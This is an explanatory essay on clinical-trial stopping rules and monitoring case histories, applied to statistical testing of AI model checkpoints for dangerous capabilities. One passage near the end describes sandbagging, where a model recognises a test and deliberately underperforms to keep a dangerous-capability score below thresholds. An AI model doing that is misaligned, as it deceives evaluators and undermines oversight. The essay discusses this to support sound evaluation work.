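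The Haybittle-Peto boundary is the simplest to apply and works whatever the timing of the looks. The interim looks push the overall risk of a false positive slightly above 5%. A cautious statistician can correct for this by subtracting 0.001 from the final threshold for each interim look, which leaves 0.046 after four. But the boundary can count a trial as a success even though the data from its last patients weakened the evidence. For example, a trial with a z-score of 3.0 at the fourth look continues, and it still succeeds if z drops to 2.1 at the end. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary falls as steeply as a boundary can without allowing this.

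In *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines*, a lecture on monitoring practice, Wittes (2022) treats each boundary as a message to the committee. Pocock's means "stop as early as you can", and O'Brien and Fleming's means "don't stop early". Some trials set a stricter rule. The heart trial CURE required z-scores of 4 in its first half and 3 in its second, at two consecutive looks at least three months apart. Requiring a repeat is an easy way to remove flukes, and it suits checkpoints well.

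### A budget for false alarms

These boundaries assume that somebody fixed the number and spacing of the looks in advance. Real committees meet when their members are free, and patients do not arrive on schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed treating the total risk of a false alarm as a budget. The trial's statisticians choose a spending function, which fixes how much of the budget the committee may have used by each point in the trial. The most popular one imitates O'Brien and Fleming:

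α*(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)]

Here t is the fraction of the planned data collected so far, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the treatment does nothing, z follows this same normal distribution (the bell curve). At t = 1 the function equals 0.025, the usual limit on the probability of falsely claiming a benefit.

The University of Washington slides work through a trial that will end after 200 deaths. The committee first meets after 58 deaths, so t = 0.29. The function allows it to spend only 0.00003, so the boundary is a z-score of 4.00. At the second meeting, after 110 deaths, cumulative spending may reach 0.0025. Taking into account that the trial did not stop at the first meeting, a computer calculates that a boundary of 2.81 uses up exactly the difference. The boundary at the end of the trial is 1.97.

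The committee can add or move meetings under this method, but not because of the results. A developer who schedules an extra test because the last score was exciting breaks the same condition.

The formula does not carry over very well to training. Successive looks at a trial measure the same treatment effect with growing precision, but each checkpoint is a slightly different model, so an old score is evidence about an old model, and t has no natural equivalent. A developer can still use the idea of a budget. If they plan 20 tests and accept a 5% overall risk of a false alarm, they can allow each test a risk of 0.25%.

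### Giving up on a trial

A committee may also recommend stopping because the trial has little chance of succeeding, which trial statisticians call futility. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability that the trial would end with a significant result given the data so far and an assumption about the rest:

CP = Φ{[z√t + θ(1 − t) − c] / √(1 − t)}

In this formula, z is the current z-score, c is the value needed at the end (usually 1.96), and θ is the final z-score that the assumed treatment effect would produce on average. The first term in the square brackets is the evidence already collected, and the second is the evidence still expected.

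In one of the slides' examples, a hepatitis B trial has 44% of its data and a z-score of −0.36, slightly in the wrong direction. Its planners had expected a final z-score of about 3. If they were right about the drug, the formula gives a 25% chance of success. If the drug does nothing, the chance is 0.2%. Committees commonly consider stopping when conditional power falls below 10% to 20%, so this trial would probably continue. With less than a quarter of the data, conditional power is rarely that low, because the calculation depends mostly on what is assumed about the remaining data.

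Stopping a trial for futility cannot create a false claim of benefit, but it can discard a drug that works. The added risk is usually small. If a trial has a 10% chance of missing a real effect and stops whenever conditional power falls to 20%, the chance of missing it rises to 12.5% at most. Conditional power also depends on how the data are analyzed. Wittes reports that in two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, it was 0% and 12% when the statisticians pooled the trials' data, but 0% and 59% when they treated each trial separately. The committee followed the pooled rule exactly. Wittes recommends that futility rules never be binding.

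### Why harm needs less proof than benefit

Symmetrical boundaries would require as much evidence to stop a trial when the drug seems harmful as when it seems beneficial. The FDA's 2024 draft says that it is usually appropriate to require less proof of harm. The trial protocol *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* gives the reason that patient safety comes first. Patients in the trial bear the risk while the committee waits for stronger evidence. Evidence of benefit also has to persuade doctors to change how they treat future patients, whereas an unproven drug can be abandoned without anyone knowing exactly how dangerous it was.

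DeMets and Ware (1982), in *Asymmetric Group Sequential Boundaries for Monitoring Clinical Trials*, turned this into a formal method. Their upper boundary, for benefit, follows O'Brien and Fleming, while the lower one makes it easier to stop early if the treatment seems useless or harmful. Bayesian methods use the probability of harm or benefit given the data and earlier knowledge. *Advantages of Bayesian monitoring methods in deciding whether and when to stop* also argues for a lower threshold for harm, and for an especially high threshold for benefit when a treatment is invasive, hazardous or very expensive.

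A lower boundary for harm produces more false alarms, and the FDA draft acknowledges that repeated safety checks carry this risk. It makes an exception when a drug appears to be working but one side effect looks worrying. The committee may then need to measure the side effect more precisely, because stopping too soon could deprive patients of a treatment whose benefits outweigh that harm.

An unplanned dual-use capability, such as skill at finding security flaws, is both a benefit to announce and a danger to contain, and the same test score is evidence for both. It makes sense to use different standards for the two, so that a developer can restrict access to a checkpoint on evidence that would be far too weak for a press release.

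### Trials that stop early overstate benefit

A treatment's apparent effect varies most when there are few results, as it did in the Contrave trial. A trial stops for benefit when the apparent effect is high, and good luck can help make it high. In a trial with one interim look at the halfway point, the researchers stop and report the effect if it is very large. Otherwise, they continue and report the average of both halves. They therefore report a lucky first half on its own but average an unlucky one with later results that are usually better.

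*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same 63 medical questions that had not. Reviewers who could not see the results judged whether the trials were similar enough to compare. For each question, the researchers divided the relative risk in the early-stopped trials by the relative risk in the others. (A relative risk of 0.8 means that treated patients had 20% fewer bad outcomes.) The ratio would average 1 if early stopping made no difference, but it averaged 0.71, which means that the early-stopped trials showed larger benefits on average.

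Where the completed trials found a 20% reduction in risk, the early-stopped ones would typically report a reduction of about 43%, and they would report a 29% reduction even where the completed trials found no effect. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

The size of the exaggeration depended on how many outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks, a trial had recorded when it stopped. The ratio was 0.37 for trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference after adjusting for the number of events. Such a rule limits how often a useless treatment passes, but it doesn't correct the estimated effect in the trials that do pass.

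Several statisticians objected in letters to *JAMA*. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor called the comparison a logical error, because each trial's own results determined which group it fell into. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes argued that excluding the early-stopped trials from the benchmark removes high results that belong in a fair average. Susan Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that early-stopped trials tend to overstate benefit, but considered the bias modest and easy to correct with existing methods.

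The objection to the benchmark seems right, so 0.71 is probably too extreme. In their reply, three of the study's researchers cited a second analysis, which compared the early-stopped trials with all trials, including the early-stopped ones, and found a ratio of 0.85. At that ratio, a true 20% reduction would still be reported as 32%. In another letter, Edward Korn, Boris Freidlin and Margaret Mooney of the US National Cancer Institute defended three early-stopped cancer trials, which they considered accurate enough, even with small samples, to improve treatment promptly. The researchers' reply gave a ratio of 0.75 for all the study's cancer and blood disease trials, close to the overall 0.71.

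Trials that stop early for futility can also substantially underestimate a treatment's effect, according to calculations discussed in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*. Unplanned looks at the data are riskier still. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, warns that researchers who look after very few events without statistical guidelines are likely to see the data at a random extreme. A lab that runs a quick test after hearing of one startling demonstration is in the same position.

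### Forty tasks and twenty checkpoints

Suppose a developer tests each of 20 checkpoints on 40 difficult tasks and wants an alarm that goes off if the model's true success rate rises. The rate is 10% throughout, so each checkpoint solves four tasks on average. Assume for now that chance affects each checkpoint's score independently.

If the developer sets the alarm at eight successes, double the usual score, a model whose ability has not changed will reach it by luck about 4.2% of the time at any one checkpoint. Over 20 checkpoints, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.958²⁰, or about 58%. Setting the alarm at 11 successes lowers the probability of a false alarm to about 0.15% at each checkpoint and about 3% over the whole run.

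The higher bar makes real improvements slower to detect. If the true success rate doubles to 20%, one checkpoint has a 56% chance of reaching eight successes but only a 16% chance of reaching 11, so the doubling would usually go unnoticed for several checkpoints.

A developer can do better by combining two thresholds. In the last row of the table below, eight successes trigger a retest on 200 new tasks of the same difficulty, and the developer concludes that the success rate has risen only if the model solves at least 32 of them.

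| Rule | False alarm at some point in 20 checkpoints | Detects a doubled rate at one checkpoint | Detects it within four checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 40 | 58% | 56% | 96% |
| 11 of 40 | 3% | 16% | 50% |
| 8 of 40, twice in a row | 3% | Not possible | 59% |
| 8 of 40, then 32 of 200 new tasks | About 0.5% | 53% | 95% |

The retest keeps almost all of the low bar's sensitivity and removes nearly all of its false alarms. It also adds little work, since an unchanged model would trigger fewer than one retest per run on average. A low bar is therefore suitable for deciding to start an investigation, where a false alarm wastes some computing and staff time, while the decision to announce that a model has a capability calls for a high bar applied to new evidence.

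The retest also gives a fairer estimate of how strong the ability is. Scores that trigger an alarm tend to be too high by chance, as do results from trials that stop early. An unchanged model that gets at least eight successes by chance averages 8.5 out of 40, or 21%, so a false alarm looks just like a real doubling. A model with a true rate of 20% that passes the bar of 11 averages 12 out of 40, or 30%. The developer should publish the retest score and leave out the score that prompted it.

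Conditional power can help a developer decide whether to finish a retest. Suppose the model has solved 10 of the first 100 new tasks and needs to solve 22 of the remaining 100. If its true rate is 20%, it has a 35% chance of doing so. If it has solved only seven, it needs 25 more, and the chance falls to 13%, low enough for many trial committees to consider stopping. A developer looking for a dangerous ability still has good reason to finish, because missing the ability would be much worse than running another 100 tasks.

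The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the example. Most developers reuse the same tasks, and a model that solves a task at one checkpoint will probably solve it at the next, so the chance of a false alarm from luck is lower than 58%. But if the 40 tasks happen to be unusually easy or hard for this model, every checkpoint repeats the error, and twenty consistent scores may look more convincing than they should. Real success rates also drift upward during training, so the developer has to decide what increase to expect before they can interpret an alarm.

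### Tests that can stop at any time

Published scores often come without a measure of uncertainty. A score of eight out of 40 is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 10% to 35%. That range is wide enough to include both a model whose true rate has not changed and one whose rate has doubled.

An ordinary interval also assumes that the tester fixed the number of tasks in advance. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on efficient evaluation of language models, points out that such intervals can fail when the tester keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good enough. It uses newer "anytime-valid" methods, whose error guarantee holds whenever the tester stops.

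Many of these methods work like a bet. The tester starts with one imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the model's success rate is still 10%. If the tester bets that the rate is 20%, each success doubles the money and each failure multiplies it by 8/9. If the rate is still 10%, the tester can't expect to profit, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and raise the alarm at $20, however many tasks that takes, with a false-alarm risk of no more than 5%. Statisticians call the amount of money an e-value.

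With eight successes out of 40, the tester has about $6, which is suggestive but not enough. The tester can then add more tasks, which an ordinary test would not allow. With 11 successes out of 40, the tester would have about $67. When 20 checkpoints are tested separately, the threshold must rise to $400 to keep the overall risk at 5%. A model with a true success rate of 20% would need about 140 tasks on average to reach that threshold.

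This freedom is especially useful for testers who hunt for weaknesses, because they usually choose each test after seeing the last result, which breaks the assumptions of most older methods. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values to control false alarms even when nobody has specified in advance which groups of tasks to examine or how to select them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian stopping method for evaluations. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares pooling different kinds of tasks with analysing them separately, and cites Pocock's 1977 paper. AI evaluation research is thus drawing on the statistics of clinical trials, although the methods are recent.

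### What more testing cannot fix

All of these methods measure how often a model succeeds on a particular test under particular conditions. Developers want to know what the model can do, which can differ from what the test results suggest for reasons other than chance.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. If poor tools halve a model's success rate from 20% to 10%, a test with 4,000 tasks will only measure the lower rate very precisely. Repeating the test on other checkpoints does not help either, because the same tools probably lower every checkpoint's score. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one, and a developer who relies on low scores has to show that the testers tried hard to elicit the ability.

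Contamination has the opposite effect. If a model's training text includes published test questions and their solutions, the model may reproduce an answer without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview discusses contamination separately for three sets of tests, covering software repair, reading scientific charts, and questions that combine images with text.

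A saturated test, one on which the best models get nearly everything right, can no longer measure improvement. A model that solves 40 out of 40 tasks might still fail up to 7% of similar ones. More seriously, the score doesn't show how much harder the tasks could have been before the model failed, so two models with perfect scores may differ enormously. Claude Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench, for example, showed that the model was strong but not how strong. A stopping rule tied to such a test would also treat every later checkpoint the same.

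The fourth problem is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Medical trials face a roughly similar problem and can blind patients to their treatment, but it is difficult to hide a test from a model that can recognise one. The model may behave more carefully than in ordinary use, or it may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging could keep the score for a dangerous ability below a threshold indefinitely. The Claude Mythos Preview card examines possible sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that it recognised a test without saying so, and experimented with suppressing those signals. Such checks are harder to interpret than a success rate, but setting a boundary on the score cannot replace them.

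### Retesting a perfect score

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The test could no longer measure improvement in Astra, and because the vulnerabilities were already known, the model might have seen relevant material in training.

OpenAI responded by building a new set of tasks, covering June to August 2026, from 20 high-severity vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. During the test it also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

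The retest addresses possible contamination better than a statistical adjustment to the old score could have, because recent vulnerabilities are less likely to be in the training data and a model can't have memorised the solution to a flaw that nobody had published. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also helps check whether the new tasks were easier than the old ones.

Twenty tasks are too few to measure a success rate well. A model that solved ten of them would have a confidence interval from about 30% to 70%. But one verified success is enough to prove that a model can sometimes do a task that almost certainly can't be done by luck, such as building a working attack on well-protected software. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question is weaker evidence because the model may have guessed. In the example with 40 tasks, a false alarm means that the success rate has not really risen from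 10%, but the model may already have a dangerous ability at that rate. Boundaries are most useful for judging how often a model succeeds, or whether it is improving faster than expected.

OpenAI used other evidence besides the new set when it decided that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and in both it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. These tests came closer to the wording of OpenAI's threshold, which concerns real, well-defended systems. The published benchmark results are for Astra with the wider access that OpenAI reserves for defensive security work, so they show more of its ability than an ordinary user would see. That setting is appropriate for judging what a model can do, but not for estimating how much harm its released version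 would cause.

Once the details of these 20 vulnerabilities circulate online, they can enter the next model's training data, and a developer that wants to repeat the check will need another set.

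## What committees did with unexpected benefit and harm

A stopping boundary deals with the outcome that a trial's planners had in mind. When a trial instead shows a benefit much larger than anyone thought possible, or deaths from a drug that doctors trusted, the committee has to judge how much of the result is real. For several well-known trials, that judgement can now be checked, because later studies or longer follow-up answered most of the questions the trials raised.

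### A leukaemia result that looked too good

In the 1990s Britain's Medical Research Council ran a trial called AML12 in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. One part compared five courses of chemotherapy with four. *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003) reports what the monitoring committee saw at its two reviews in 1998 and how the comparison turned out. The paper uses hazard ratios, which compare death rates in two groups of patients. A ratio of 0.47 means the death rate was 53% lower with five courses.

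| Analysis | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 1998 | 0.47 | 0.29 to 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Second review, 1998 | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.80 | 0.002 |
| Later analysis, 1,078 patients | 1.09 | 0.87 to 1.37 | 0.4 |

The widths of the intervals imply about 65 deaths at the first review, 110 at the second and 300 in the later analysis.

The committee let the comparison continue, mainly because its members did not believe that one extra course could halve the death rate. By the later analysis the two groups had almost the same death rate, so patients assigned to the fifth course must have died more often than the others in the second part of the trial. Wheatley and Clayton report that nobody found a clinical explanation, such as a change in the kind of patient who joined, and they consider chance the most likely cause. A later trial, AML15, tested a fifth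 course again, and *Defining the Optimal Total Number of Chemotherapy Courses in Younger Patients* notes that neither trial found a benefit.

Wheatley and Clayton conclude that committees should not use fixed stopping rules based on a predetermined p-value. The AML12 trial supports this less well than it first seems to, because a strict fixed rule would also have kept the trial going. The results at both reviews would have crossed Pocock's boundary, which is a p-value of 0.016 when there are five looks, but not the 0.001 threshold that Haybittle and Peto require.

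### Losartan and a second trial

The ELITE trial compared two drugs for older patients with heart failure, the newer losartan and the established captopril, mainly to see which did less damage to the kidneys. According to Relias Media's *Surprising Benefit of Losartan in Congestive Heart Failure*, kidney function worsened in about 10.5% of patients on each drug during 48 weeks of treatment. Unexpectedly, fewer patients died on losartan than on captopril. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluation of Losartan in the Elderly* (2010) gives death rates of 4.8% and 8.7%, respectively, with a p-value of 0.035.

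This was much weaker evidence than the AML12 committee had. Death was one of several secondary measures, any of which might have looked significant by chance. Most of the apparent gain came from fewer sudden deaths, 5 on losartan against 14 on captopril. A combined measure of death and hospital admission for heart failure favoured losartan, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the investigators had added that measure only at the end of the study.

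ELITE had already finished, so nobody had to decide whether to stop it. The investigators designed a new trial, ELITE II, to check ELITE's result. According to *Effects of losartan versus captopril on mortality*, ELITE II made death from any cause its main measure and recruited at 288 sites in 45 countries. *Effect of losartan compared with captopril on mortality* reports that the trial enrolled 3,152 patients, followed them for a median of 555 days and found no significant difference in deaths between the two drugs.

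The outside evidence in losartan's favour was also wrong. The result contradicted smaller trials and a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of several trials), according to the American College of Cardiology's *Losartan Heart Failure Survival Study* (2010). Doctors continued to prescribe captopril and related drugs first, with losartan as an option for patients who could not tolerate them.

### Carvedilol, a surprise that lasted

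*The effect of carvedilol on morbidity and mortality* (1996) describes four linked American trials of carvedilol, a beta-blocker (a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure), in 1,094 patients with heart failure. Of these, 696 took carvedilol and 398 took a placebo. The researchers had designed the trials around measures such as exercise capacity, and most patients were due to take part for only six months. But 7.8% of the placebo group died, compared with 3.2% of the carvedilol group, a 65% reduction in risk (confidence interval 39% to 80%). The committee recommended stopping the trials early.

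The percentages are based on few deaths. Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?* gives the counts as 31 on placebo and 22 on carvedilol, fewer in total than the AML12 committee had at its first review. The FDA's outside advisers initially voted against approving carvedilol for heart failure, and the agency approved it only in 1997. The dispute was about what a p-value means for an outcome that no trial was designed to test. If researchers can pick the most striking of many results afterwards, the usual 5% risk of a false alarm no longer applies. But death is hardly an arbitrary choice of outcome, since every committee monitoring a heart failure trial counts deaths from the start.

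The death counts alone could not show that carvedilol was a safer bet than a fifth course of chemotherapy. Suppose a sceptical committee begins by assuming that a new treatment probably does little, and is 95% sure that the true hazard ratio lies between 0.7 and 1.43. It can combine this belief with the data by weighting each according to its precision:

log(combined ratio) = log(observed ratio) × D / (D + B)

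Here D is one divided by the squared standard error of the observed log ratio, and B is the same quantity for the starting belief, about 30. For the second AML12 review, D is about 28, and the observed ratio of 0.55 becomes 0.75. For carvedilol, D is about 12, and the more extreme ratio of 0.35 becomes 0.74. The sceptic would expect either treatment to reduce deaths by about a quarter.

Other evidence gave better reasons to trust carvedilol. Earlier trials had shown that beta-blockers improve heart function and symptoms, and in this programme hospital admissions for heart problems fell by 27%. A further trial, COPERNICUS, then tested the drug in 2,289 patients with advanced heart failure. It too stopped early, in March 2000, on its own committee's advice, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Copernicus Trial Shows Major Mortality Reduction With Carvedilol In Advanced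 Heart Failure*. *Effect of carvedilol on survival in severe chronic heart failure* reports 190 deaths on placebo and 130 on carvedilol, a 35% reduction. These patients were sicker than those in the first programme, so the results can't be compared exactly, but the estimated reduction in deaths fell from 65% to 35%, which is in the direction that the bias of early stopping would predict.

### The heart rhythm drugs that raised deaths

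After a heart attack, people with many premature heartbeats are about four times as likely to die as those with few. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats very effectively, and they widely assumed that the drugs saved lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test that assumption. DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes what the trial's committee did at each step.

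The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients and give them encainide, flecainide, moricizine or placebo. Each patient first tried the drugs, and only patients whose premature beats fell by at least 80% joined the main comparison. The investigators were so confident the drugs would help that they planned a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit. When the committee met in March 1987, before enrolment began, it demanded stronger evidence of benefit and added a boundary for harm, which nobody expected to need.

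The committee saw the first results in September 1988. Its members had chosen to see the groups under code letters, to stay objective. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in group X and 19 among 571 in group Y. If the drugs had no effect, 22 deaths would split that unevenly in only about one in 1,200 trials. But only 5% of the expected deaths had occurred, and the trial was meant to study long-term use. The committee made no recommendation, did not ask which group was which, and planned to meet again in six months.

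This looks like a serious mistake, since group Y was the one taking the drugs. It is easier to defend because, as DeMets and Friedman add, some clinics had not yet reported all their deaths. With the missing reports included, the September count would have been 10 against 22, which would not have crossed the boundary for harm. Chance produces such a split about once in 20 trials. If the committee had stopped the trial in September, its evidence would have weakened once those reports arrived. Even so, the members could have asked for the missing reports and the code at once, and either request would have taken very little effort.

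In January 1989 the centre that compiled the data each month warned the sponsor that the gap between the two groups was growing. In a conference call on 2 March the committee learned which group was on the drugs, and it asked staff to check that the treatment labels were correct and to collect unreported deaths from every clinic. By the committee's April meeting the staff had confirmed the figures, which the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives as 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo. The committee recommended dropping both drugs. The sponsor heard the same day, and investigators, regulators and the public heard soon afterwards because many people outside the trial were taking the drugs.

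Too few patients on moricizine had died to judge the drug, and its early trend was slightly favourable, so the trial continued with moricizine alone. In the old design, all patients had taken active drugs during the trial period before randomisation, so nobody could say whether the deaths in that period were unusual. In the new design, patients were randomly assigned to moricizine or placebo for those first two weeks too. In April 1991 the committee saw 12 sudden deaths on moricizine during those weeks and 3 on placebo. The difference was still short of the boundary, but the committee chose to meet again in three months instead of the usual six. By July the count was 15 to 3, and the main comparison had less than a 10% chance of ever showing a benefit. The committee recommended ending the trial.

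### Torcetrapib and the good cholesterol

People with more HDL, often called good cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% in a year and lowered LDL, the harmful kind, by 25%. To find out whether these changes prevented heart attacks and strokes, Pfizer ran the ILLUMINATE trial, in which 15,067 patients at high risk took the cholesterol drug atorvastatin with or without torcetrapib. Pfizer planned to follow them for four and a half years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), but the trial ended after a median follow-up of 550 days.

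The committee monitoring Pfizer's torcetrapib trial received a safety report every month and a fuller analysis every quarter, according to Patient Care Online. In early November 2006 it told Pfizer there was no reason to stop. About a month later it had counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those not taking it, and it recommended ending the trial. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports that nobody at Pfizer had seen the data before 2 December. Pfizer announced that day it was stopping every trial of the drug.

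If torcetrapib had no effect on deaths, chance would split 133 deaths that unevenly in slightly under 1% of trials. The AML12 committee had stronger statistical evidence of benefit and still waited. Pfizer also acted without knowing why patients were dying. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, an obvious possible cause of the deaths, but patients whose pressure rose more died less often than the rest. Later work on a related drug suggests that the danger may have been specific to torcetrapib. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* reports that evacetrapib also improved cholesterol but left the rate of heart problems unchanged, with a hazard ratio of 1.01.

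In both CAST and ILLUMINATE, the drug changed a measurement that doctors associated with survival, as its designers intended, but patients still died.

### Hormone therapy and a combined index

A treatment that prevents one disease and causes another is harder to judge. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested hormone pills in women past menopause, mainly to see whether they prevented heart disease. Breast cancer was the main safety concern. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) explains how the committee prepared for mixed results.

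The trial's statisticians invented results with different combinations of benefit and harm, and asked each committee member whether to stop, continue or remain undecided. Members learned from the answers how their colleagues thought, before any real data could influence them. These discussions led to a global index, which records the first serious event each woman has from a fixed list: heart disease, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, hip fracture, several cancers, or death from another cause.

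The index served as a second check. The committee would consider stopping for benefit only if heart disease crossed its boundary for benefit and the index also showed a clear overall benefit. It would consider stopping for harm if any one disease crossed its boundary for harm and the index pointed towards harm, with a z-score below −1. The planners set a stricter boundary for harm for the other diseases than for breast cancer, because checking so many diseases raised the risk of a false alarm. Every event in the index had equal weight, so a hip fracture counted as much as a stroke. The planners considered weighting the diseases by severity but found the weights too hard to settle. Anderson and colleagues think the most important feature of the index may be that the planners fixed it in advance, so nobody could choose its contents to suit the results.

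The trial of estrogen plus progestin enrolled 16,608 women. Its planners wrongly believed that hormones take years to affect disease, so the main statistic gave early events little weight and counted events fully only after three years for heart disease and ten for cancer. In August 1998 another trial, in women who already had heart disease, reported more heart problems in the first year of treatment, and this trial's interim data showed the same pattern. The committee kept the planned statistic but also asked for an unweighted one. In 2000 and 2001 the committee had the investigators warn participants about the risk of heart attacks, strokes and clots, without giving figures, and let the trial continue.

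The data to the end of February 2002 looked like this:

| Outcome | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 160 | 119 | 1.29 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | 1.41 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 66 | 31 | 1.99 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 160 | 116 | 1.28 |
| Colorectal cancer | 41 | 63 | 0.61 |
| Hip fracture | 42 | 61 | 0.64 |
| Global index | 713 | 592 | 1.14 |

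The weighted z-score for breast cancer was −3.19, beyond its boundary of −2.32, and the index was −1.62. Before the committee met, the statisticians added two more months of data to guard against a chance result. The breast cancer score weakened to −2.92 but remained beyond the boundary. On 31 May the committee unanimously recommended stopping the trial about three years early.

The committee may have been too slow. *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues) reports that the committee spent several years deliberating over the early harm to the heart. Participants bore that risk in the meantime, although they had heard about it. The risk was small in absolute terms, about seven extra cases of heart disease for every 10,000 women taking hormones for a year. Because so many women were already taking these pills on their doctors'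 advice, an ambiguous result might have changed nothing.

A parallel trial tested estrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had hysterectomies. By August 2003, the index showed 623 events in each group. Strokes were more frequent on estrogen but had not crossed their boundary, and breast cancer was unexpectedly less frequent. The committee could not agree on a recommendation. The sponsor convened a separate panel to review the results and ended the trial in February 2004 because of the strokes and the lack of benefit to the heart. In 2020, after about 20 years of follow-up, Rowan Chlebowski and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that women assigned to the combined pills had more breast cancer than those on placebo, while women assigned to estrogen alone had less.

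### Aducanumab and a stop that left the question open

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen ended two large trials of aducanumab, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. The committee had followed the pooled futility rule in Wittes's example, although one trial looked far more promising on its own.

In October 2019 Biogen announced that results received after the cut-off date for that analysis had changed the conclusion. In one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo. In the other, which had the same design, the high dose did not slow decline. Biogen attributed the difference to a protocol change that had allowed more patients to receive the full dose, and said that the successful trial had benefited more from the change because it started later.

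That may be right, but the company offered the explanation after seeing the results, and chance can also make one of two identical trials look good. In November 2020, ten of eleven outside advisers to the FDA rejected the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug works, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021 because it removed amyloid plaques, deposits in the brain associated with the disease. The agency required another trial to confirm a benefit to patients, but Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 without completing that trial.

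Pooling the results made sense only if both trials were measuring the same effect, and the interim results had already made that doubtful. Continuing for a few more months would have taken little more than money and patients' time, and could have allowed both trials to finish properly. We still don't know whether the final results would have favoured the drug.

### Working rules for a surprise

An implausible benefit calls for more evidence. If a small change to a treatment seems to do more than whole new treatments usually achieve, luck or an error is the more likely explanation. It is dangerous to apply the same reasoning to harm. Experts would have called the CAST deaths implausible, and nobody could explain the deaths in ILLUMINATE. An AI developer who sees an implausibly high score should first check the test for leaked answers or faulty scoring, but should meanwhile treat the checkpoint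 as though the score were true.

Outside evidence helps most when it doesn't share the weaknesses of the original result. The 1998 hormone trial was valuable to the Women's Health Initiative because other researchers had found the same early harm in different patients. Like ELITE, the small trials that favoured losartan recorded too few deaths. A developer could use another group's tests, or a careful reading of the model's transcripts, to find errors that a second test with the same tools would repeat.

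How long a committee should wait depends on the harm the wait could do and what it will reveal. The AML12 committee expected many more deaths to be reported whatever it decided, and neither group was missing a proven treatment. CAST's six-month wait was a worse choice because the possible harm was death and a few weeks of checking could have answered the most urgent questions. A committee can also bring its next meeting forward, as the CAST members did in 1991, but this option is easy to overlook when the official choices are to stop or continue.

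Harm justifies stopping a trial on weaker evidence than benefit does. The Women's Health Initiative planned for a 10% risk of a false alarm for harm and 5% for benefit, and Pfizer gave up torcetrapib on evidence of harm that would have been too weak to sell the drug if it had shown benefit. However, DeMets, Pocock and Julian stress in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* that when to stop also depends on the disease and the treatment. If thousands of people already take a drug, stopping at the first bad sign may not convince their doctors, and the harm then continues outside the trial. DeMets and Friedman give this as one reason the CAST committee needed persuasive data.

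A surprise should then become the main question of a new study, with enough participants to answer it and none of the data that raised it. ELITE II overturned its predecessor's finding this way, and COPERNICUS confirmed carvedilol's benefit but nearly halved the estimate of its size. The redesigned CAST also added a comparison group, which the first version lacked. For a developer, a retest on new tasks serves the same purpose and may take only days.

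These rules come from a biased sample. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006) collected 29 case histories in *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, largely from their own and their colleagues' experience, and concluded that no single rule can replace a committee's judgement. Trials become case histories because something dramatic happened, so the collection illustrates how committees reason well or badly but can't be used to estimate what share of surprises turn out to be real.

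### What waiting costs patients

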